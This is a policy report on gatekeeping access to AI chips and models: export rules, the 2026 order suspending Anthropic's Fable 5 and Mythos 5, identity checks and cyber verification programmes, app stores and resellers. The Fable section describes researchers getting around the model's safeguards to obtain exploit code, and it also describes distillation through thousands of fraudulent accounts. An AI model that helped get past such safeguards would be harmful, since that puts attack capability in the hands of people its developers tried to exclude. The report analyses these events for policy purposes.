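Suppose a data centre in Singapore receives an order for 1,000 H100s from a local software company. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the software company, and a firm in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The data centre needs a licence to fill the order because the ultimate parent is in China.

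Now suppose the Shenzhen firm has only a 10% stake and the founder, a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, owns the rest. BIS expects the data centre to discover the stake, because the "robust due diligence" it asks for covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country. But neither the small Chinese stake nor the founder's citizenship makes the customer's parent company Chinese. A data centre that refuses all companies with Chinese founders or investors goes further than the licence duty requires, as did the employers who rejected anyone with a foreign accent.

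The duty also applies to companies that sell servers to data centres. They must ask who will rent the servers, and will usually have to rely on the data centre's answer. Exporters were already supposed to trace who owns the buyer, and the new rule extends this to the buyer's customers. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that licence requirements for chip sales depend on where the buyer has its headquarters, and advises exporters to identify the ultimate beneficial owner.

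A firm cannot avoid the duty by asking no questions. US export law treats a company as knowing a fact if it was aware of a high probability that the fact was true, and the authorities can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to find out. This standard is stricter than one that requires actual knowledge, but it allows for honest mistakes. Firms have to decide how much investigation is enough, because the rule gives them no safe harbour like the one for British employers.

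BIS has also tried to make buyers in China act as gatekeepers. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies applying for a licence to sell certain chips to China must show that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. American inspectors will find it hard to check whether a company in China is turning away customers whom the Chinese government favours.

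### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company can still use chips in the United States, because the rule covers chips that leave the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in America and use them from abroad. Other export rules can apply if a provider knows that a model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but few customers will volunteer that they have such a purpose. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have made American providers identify their foreign customers.

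Shell companies are a more obvious threat to the rule. A customer can put a nominee in charge of a company in a country with secretive ownership records, and a data centre operator has less power than a court to make the company reveal who controls it. But the operator has some advantages over a bank. It has few customers of this size, can afford to investigate them, and can ask how a new company with no products will pay $13 million a year.

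But some data centre operators may prefer not to look closely at their customers. In the case that drew attention to the loophole, officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Nobody has proved the allegations, but they illustrate why a rule that relies on operators' honesty also needs inspections.

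A customer could also split its order among several providers. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share work and data as a single system, but ten unrelated providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without any of them exceeding the threshold. None would know about the others, whereas banks can share their suspicions with each other.

Splitting an order makes little difference to inference, because copies of a finished model do not need to communicate. It slows training, because the chips have to exchange data over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. Still, in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines from 30 providers across three continents. That run took less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, so it does not prove that anyone could train a frontier model this way. But a customer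 would find it much easier to coordinate several clusters just below the threshold than machines from 30 providers.

Some training needs so little computing power that a customer could stay below the threshold without splitting the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the model matched leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 H100s could do the same work in about five months and stay just below the threshold. Developers also need to run many experiments before the final run, but they could spread those among several providers.

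Researchers disagree about what this means for thresholds in general. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that computing power is still a good first filter because it can be measured before a model exists, but that regulators should then examine the model itself. A first filter is more useful for deciding whom to investigate than whom to refuse. The November rule uses the threshold for both, although BIS can approve a customer when it considers the licence application.

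Finally, the rule does not affect Chinese-made chips with no American technology, and it does little about chips already in China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that equals about a million H100s, or over a thousand times the threshold.

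The estimate rests partly on private data and partly on trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped them. The figures also include ordinary servers, though Nanos and colleagues argue from the high average prices that many must be AI servers. The true number may be well below a million, but even a tenth of that would give Chinese developers a large alternative to renting abroad.

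### How the industry responded

Suppliers began restricting Chinese customers before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. A higher price suggests that evasion was becoming harder, although it could also reflect growing demand.

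Other firms have pulled back further. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule was presumably meant to stop some of this business. But it requires a licence for these countries rather than banning sales, so a complete halt also affects universities, hospitals and start-ups with no connection to China.

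The companies' reaction resembles de-risking by banks. A server maker earns a limited profit on each sale to Malaysia, while the penalty for breaking export rules can be twice the value of the transaction. Some shipments may resume once BIS starts issuing licences.

Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". If BIS now says that deals its own opinions seemed to permit were breaches, data centres may refuse customers they can lawfully serve today, in case the government changes its mind again. A statute would give them a firmer basis for deciding whom to serve. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate had not passed it when ABC News reported on the new rule.

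A provider with fewer than about 760 H100s cannot exceed the threshold unless BIS counts it together with a linked data centre. A slightly larger provider has to set up checks for perhaps one or two customers. In an invented example, staff and legal advice for these checks cost $500,000 a year, which is 5% of revenue for a provider that earns $10 million but 0.05% for one that earns $1 billion. Because the checks would take a larger share of their revenue, many smaller providers will probably cap what they rent to Chinese customers or stop serving them.

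Small providers in the five added countries are at a further disadvantage because they need licences even to buy chips for domestic customers. A hospital in São Paulo that wants to run its own AI model can still rent from an American company with a data centre in Brazil. But if Brazilian competitors cannot get chips, the hospital may have to pay more, and its access will depend on a foreign provider that must also obey any future US government orders.

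## AI developers that must decide who may use a model

US export rules can cut off people who use a model as well as companies that rent the chips. In June 2026, for example, a government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI also check some users voluntarily, mainly to keep hackers away from their models' most dangerous abilities.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company gave Fable strong safeguards and offered it to the public. It gave Mythos fewer safeguards and released it only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

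Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon alerted the government.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users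 that night. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

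If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. But its claim rests on its own tests, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. The government had given no official explanation by 18 June, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's account against the government's. Nearly 80 security experts and executives asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

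Officials had earlier objected to a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reportedly because they thought the company was too close to China. They considered export controls then too, but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access. Anthropic could easily remove one named customer, but it had no list of which users were foreigners.

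On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations not on the list had to wait for access, and Fable remained unavailable to everyone.

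The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government had ordered Anthropic to exclude people by nationality, but the main technical fix restricted what everyone could ask, including Americans.

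### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without consulting the public. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. But it had never used export law to control the mere use of an AI model, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

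Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and he did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

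The main doubt is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who gets a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, probably receives the technology, but someone who types a question receives only an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, in line with its earlier opinions on rented computing power.

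The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out the source code from it.

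In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes another possible argument, that export law defines "technology" broadly enough that it might cover an answer with information needed to build a cyberattack tool. Most answers contain no such information, so to justify banning all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which is disputed. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". Both doubt that remote use is an export. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

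The government may also have skipped required steps. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies, and whether it had held other developers' models to the same standard. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

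### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the order in court, so one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). They would have lost access even if Anthropic had managed to keep serving Americans.

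Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC, and asked it to set the order aside. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from controls. Legion called the harm to its business "existential", because competitors would get ahead while it waited.

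Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who warned that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The lawsuit ended without a ruling, so nobody knows whether a court would uphold another such order.

### Ordering a check that does not exist yet

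The order depended on users' citizenship, so an American in Paris was allowed to use Fable while a French student in Boston was not. Anthropic had no reason to record citizenship. A user's internet address or payment card may suggest where they live, but it doesn't reveal their citizenship.

Even a passport would not always have shown whether someone counted as foreign. Export law does not treat lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign, so Anthropic would have had to ask someone with a French passport for a green card too. Business accounts were harder to check because the order applied to each person who used the model, and checking Legion's account would only have identified an American company. Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check its own staff, and customers that build products on the model to check their users.

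Anthropic also had too little time to check its users. Its identity check usually takes a user less than five minutes, but the company had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people and had only 90 minutes to comply. By contrast, the websites that had to check British users' ages had known about the duty long in advance. If Anthropic had left the models on while it checked people, it would have broken the order whenever a foreigner used them. It therefore refused everyone, as a bank does when it rejects a whole group because it can't afford to check each member.

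The department could have started with the solution it reached on 26 June, a list of organisations whose staff could use the model regardless of nationality. Anthropic already knew which organisation held each business account, so the list needed no new checks on individuals. The department could then have given Anthropic a few months to start verifying everyone else. The case for acting at once depends on how dangerous Fable was. Leaving the model available for months would have been reckless if the flaw let attackers do serious harm, and even a total shutdown might have been justified. The shutdown was hard to justify if the vulnerabilities were minor.

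Officials and developers had no agreed way to settle that question. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale might prevent a similar dispute, although companies will have an interest in rating their own failures as mild.

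HSF Kramer reports that during the shutdown Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, the company could carry out a similar order without shutting out Americans. But a government may be quicker to order a company to exclude foreigners if its own citizens keep their access.

### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

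Anthropic checks flagged accounts, and may also ask for identification when a user wants certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. It accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects photocopies, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs, including driving licences on phones.

An outside firm, Persona, collects and stores the ID and any selfie for Anthropic. Anthropic can look at the records, for example during an appeal, but does not keep its own copies, and it says it doesn't train models on them. Users who fail the check can try again several times, perhaps with better lighting or another document, and then ask for help through a form. Users whose accounts Anthropic has closed can appeal to its safeguards team, but they have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form.

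The identity check is separate from monitoring what people type. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, whether or not it has asked for their ID. It has acknowledged that the retention requirement has real drawbacks with customers.

OpenAI's "verified organisation" process, which dates from April 2025, checks developers who want to build software on some of its most advanced models. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported at the time that an organisation's representative had to show a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open many accounts. According to OpenAI, passing does not guarantee access, because some models also need separate approval.

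Failing the check could be hard to undo. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described uploading an ID, taking a selfie and seeing a message that the check had succeeded. The settings page then showed "Identity rejected", and the developer could neither try again nor use GPT-5. A reply to another rejected user, in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, said that support staff could not reset a failed check. That user could keep using the older models. Such posts can't show how common the problem was, and OpenAI may have changed the process since. But allowing only one attempt is harsh when a camera or software problem can cause the failure.

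### Verified access for security work

Security researchers often have to do what attackers do, such as writing code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous. A classifier cannot easily tell from a request for such code who sent it or why, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

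Developers combine strict filters for the public with looser ones for people they have checked, which reduces the number of legitimate requests they block. As an invented example, suppose users send a million legitimate security requests a day and attackers send 1,000. A cautious classifier might block 95% of the attackers' requests and 20% of the legitimate ones, which would stop 950 harmful requests and 200,000 legitimate ones. If verified users send half of the legitimate requests and the classifier lets all of those through, wrongful blocks fall to 100,000 without helping any unverified attacker.

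Anthropic's version is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers in October 2026. Members get models with looser cybersecurity safeguards, including newer versions of Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Organisations | Organisations |
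| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must describe their security work, and access depends on their purpose as well as their identity. In a September 2026 email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic told a new member that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".

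Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work. It must also confirm that it checks its staff's backgrounds and controls the devices they use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

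Members give up some privacy because Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse, and people may review what its automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from this storage. At every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and those who qualify for a lower tier receive it while they wait. Approved members are still sometimes wrongly blocked. Anthropic advises them to check first that their administrator has switched on the access and that the work falls within their tier.

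OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added more tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. Individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and companies describe the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that the benefits depend on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last test is likely to favour well-known firms over beginners.

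Verified accounts are attractive to thieves because a stolen one comes with looser safeguards. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't set one up return to the ordinary level of access. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for its lowest tier, as it already does for the higher tiers.

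OpenAI also passes some of the legal risk to its customers. It says the programme's terms generally require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the rules and a third party claims damages. This gives customers a strong reason to watch their own staff. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply, so a small security firm may decide that it can't afford the risk.

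### Who is left out

Some Claude users have reported being banned after uploading Russian passports. The cause is unconfirmed, but it may be a rule about location. Anthropic's listed reasons for closing accounts after verification include opening an account from an unsupported place, being under 18 and breaking its terms. If the verification software flags Russian passport holders as having signed up in Russia, it could ban someone who lives in New Zealand.

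OpenAI's 2025 rule could exclude such a person more directly, because it required an ID from a supported country and Russia was not one. Someone who had moved to New Zealand but had only Russian papers would apparently have failed verification. When a user asked about this on the company's forum, in *Organization Verification Policy*, another pointed out that the verification software recognised Russian internal passports and that OpenAI in effect advised people on its help page to try. OpenAI also warns that using its API from an unlisted country may lead to a block or suspension.

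Researchers can lose access even when a government trusts them. The June order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models' safety. The list of 26 June restored access to Mythos for American institutions first, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

Anthropic's programme can also turn away organisations because of where they are. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company said it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a careful security firm in a country with an intrusive government can do little about them. Anthropic may refuse the firm because of what that government might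 do, much as correspondent banks dropped foreign banks because of the risks their customers posed.

The paperwork is a bigger problem for small firms. A new company with one certified tester and no public record cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled that person is. Freelancers cannot get it under their own names either. People who reach Claude through another company's product also depend on that company. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a customer who wanted to join learned that only enterprise teams could at the time.

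The checks also create a store of passport and face images. Persona's contract restricts how it can use them, and Anthropic requires it to delete them under set retention limits. But a contractor also held the data stolen from Discord's users. An AI company's records can be more revealing than a chat platform's age appeals, because people ask models about their health, their marriages and their politics. Anyone who obtains both a user's verification record and chat history can connect those questions to a name. Anthropic will disclose verification data in response to a valid legal demand.

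People who want to stay anonymous can choose a developer that does not ask for ID or run an open-weight model on their own computer. Those models may be less capable, and attackers can use them too. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that freedom of expression requires access to the best tools and that restricting them threatens people's rights without making anyone safer. The claim about safety depends on attackers having good substitutes, so it weakens as the restricted models pull further ahead of the rest.

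### How much misuse the checks prevent

OpenAI says it expects its checks to reduce the risk of misuse substantially when combined with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse. This appears in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form.

The most specific figure, Anthropic's 99%, measures how often a classifier blocks one technique. It does not measure how many attackers the identity checks stopped. A count of refused applicants would not either, since many may have been honest people with blurry photographs or too little evidence. To estimate the benefit of the checks, researchers would need to compare how often verified accounts and similar unchecked accounts are misused.

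Identity checks are likely to have some effect, because a criminal who has given a real name is easier to trace, and one who uses a stolen identity has to get past the selfie check as well as obtain the document. But the checks will not reveal a trusted employee misusing a genuine account, so both companies also need to monitor what verified users do.

### Legal duties and company choices

For 18 days in June, Anthropic was legally required to deny foreigners access to two models, even if a court might later have found the order unlawful. The rest of the system is mostly voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly creates no licensing requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI designed their own identity checks and security programmes, though some of Anthropic's checks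 may be based on the unspecified "legal obligations" it cites.

The government still has considerable influence over these choices. On the day Lutnick approved the Mythos list, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. After the department lifted the controls on Mythos, Anthropic kept coordinating with officials on which other partners could use it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

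Anthropic wants part of this to become law. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute could also give users a way to challenge a refusal. Legion could sue because the government had issued an order, but a security firm that Anthropic turns down after talking privately with officials can only apply again, and may never learn that the government was involved.

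## Resellers, app stores and sites that host AI models

Many people use an AI model through a cloud marketplace, an app or a download site, and have no account with its developer. The firms that run these services could do some of the checking. A few laws already require checks, but most of these laws make the firm check the product instead of the user.

### What each firm knows about the user

Cloud marketplaces, such as Amazon Bedrock, sell businesses access to models from many developers. If a travel agency builds a chatbot with one of these models, the marketplace doesn't know which travellers use it.

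A routing service, such as OpenRouter, gives a programmer one account and one bill for hundreds of models and passes each request to the chosen model. The service knows which account sent each request, while the model's developer may see only traffic from the service.

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, lets people download most of them without an account. A model's publisher can require users to log in and share their contact details first, but Hugging Face can't see what anyone does with the model after downloading it.

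| Firm | What it knows about the user | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Business name, payments, amount of use | Access to the model |
| Routing service | Account, payments, requests | Access to all its models |
| App store | Account, downloads, purchases | The app's listing and updates |
| Model-hosting site | Sometimes only an internet address | Future downloads |

### European duties on importers and distributors

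The EU's AI Act will make some sellers check "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. For example, a French company that brings a Canadian firm's hiring software to the European market under the Canadian brand is an importer. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, it must verify that the Canadian firm has assessed the software against the Act's requirements, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. It must also check that the software comes with instructions and carries the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU rules.

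If the importer has good reason to think the software breaks the rules or its papers are forged, it must hold the product back until someone fixes the problem. If the software is dangerous, the importer must also tell the Canadian firm and the authorities. It must keep the key documents for ten years.

A company that resells the software after that is a distributor and has lighter duties under Article 24. It must check the marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions, and hold the product back if it has reason to believe the product fails the requirements. If it has already sold the product, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure someone else in the chain does. Importers and distributors that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

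*Obligations of Importers, Distributors and Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* (Kiejnich-Kruk, 2025) analyses when a seller takes on the provider's much heavier duties, for example by putting its own name on the software or substantially modifying it.

None of these duties applies yet, so there is no enforcement record. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

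The checks should stop some products with missing papers, but a seller can do little about a false assessment that looks genuine. The checks also don't keep out dangerous customers. A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system by itself, so a company that resells access to Claude or Gemini will usually have none of these duties. The Act doesn't mention app stores by name. Its definition of a distributor may cover a store that sells a high-risk app, but regulators or courts will have to settle that.

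### China's registration and app-store checks

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. Under separate rules from January 2023, providers of AI-generated media must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, which in China is linked to an identity document.

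The 2023 rules also require app stores to check that such an app has completed its assessment and registration, and to refuse or remove it if it hasn't. Since 1 September 2025, stores have had to ask every developer whether its app generates content with AI and, if it does, check how the app labels that content.

App stores have enforced these rules on a large scale. Shortly before the August 2023 rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store, according to press counts, and told developers that such services needed a permit. In June 2025 the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, chatbots and other AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. That figure is the regulator's own, and it doesn't show whether people stopped using the banned products or found them elsewhere.

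The Chinese system also shows that effective gatekeepers will enforce bad rules as well as good ones. Registered services must follow the government's line on politics, so an app store that removes a chatbot for discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is complying with its duty. A count of false refusals would not include this harm, because the rule itself excludes the app.

### Undressing apps

AI "undressing" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, usually of a woman or girl who has not consented. Their operators are often anonymous and abroad, so campaigners and officials have pressured the firms they depend on.

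In April 2024 Apple removed three apps that could undress people in photographs, after the news site 404 Media pointed them out. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, with some in both. Apple removed 28, but later restored two after their developers submitted new versions. Google suspended several.

Both stores' policies already prohibited sexual material of this kind, so their reviewers had missed it or failed to act. Some of the apps presented themselves as general image editors, which made them harder to spot. The stores also have a conflict of interest, because they usually take a commission of 15% to 30%. The watchdog estimated the apps' total revenue at $117 million, so at those rates Apple and Google would have received $18 million to $35 million, though much of that may have come from harmless uses of the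 same apps.

Apple and Google were more cautious with a larger company. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its AI model, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until the company fixed the problem. The apps stayed in the stores, and X restricted the feature. This was the better remedy, because removing X would have cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. However, a small developer would probably have lost its listing.

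Websites have been harder to suppress. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 about ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California. In July 2025 the publication *Indicator* counted 85 such sites, with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them. The two lists were compiled differently, so we can't tell whether the number of sites rose, but users clearly still had plenty of alternatives after the lawsuit.

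Payment firms can hurt a site without finding its operator. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged payment companies to do more to cut off sellers of fake intimate images and the tools that make them. A few months earlier, a card processor had dropped Civitai, a site for sharing AI models that generate images, over sexual content. Within days Civitai banned models made to depict real people. But users had saved many of these models, and in July 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The processor's decision also affected artists on Civitai who had never made an image of a real person.

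Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law does not cover the tools used to make such images. In the EU, two new bans on AI systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. One covers systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, as Tech Jack Solutions explained when negotiators agreed the text. How much this ban covers may depend largely on the word "designed", because a general image editor can also make such images.

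### Resold access to commercial models

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that users there were never authorised to use its coding tool, Claude Code. Demand is still high, and IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building were reselling access to AI models and that China had tens of thousands of resellers. The building is in the city's main technology district, so the count there is weak evidence about the rest of China, and the national figure is third-hand.

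Most of these customers may have ordinary reasons for wanting Claude. IANS describes scholars and engineers who prefer it to Chinese models for writing code. Buying through a reseller puts their privacy at risk, since the reseller may be able to read everything they send. But resellers also serve the people Anthropic most wants to exclude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so checking accounts one at a time might reveal nothing unusual.

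Legitimate intermediaries can be a weak point too. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had unauthorised access to Claude Code. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that barred firms had allegedly used overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic responded by closing accounts and expanding its detection systems. A legal duty on cloud marketplaces to identify a customer's parent company, as data centres abroad now must under the US chip rule, would help, but it would do little about an underground reseller that is already breaking the developer's terms.

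Attackers use the same market. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said costs had fallen largely because hacking programs were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each. An attacker banned by a developer can buy access from a reseller or switch to a model that needs no account.

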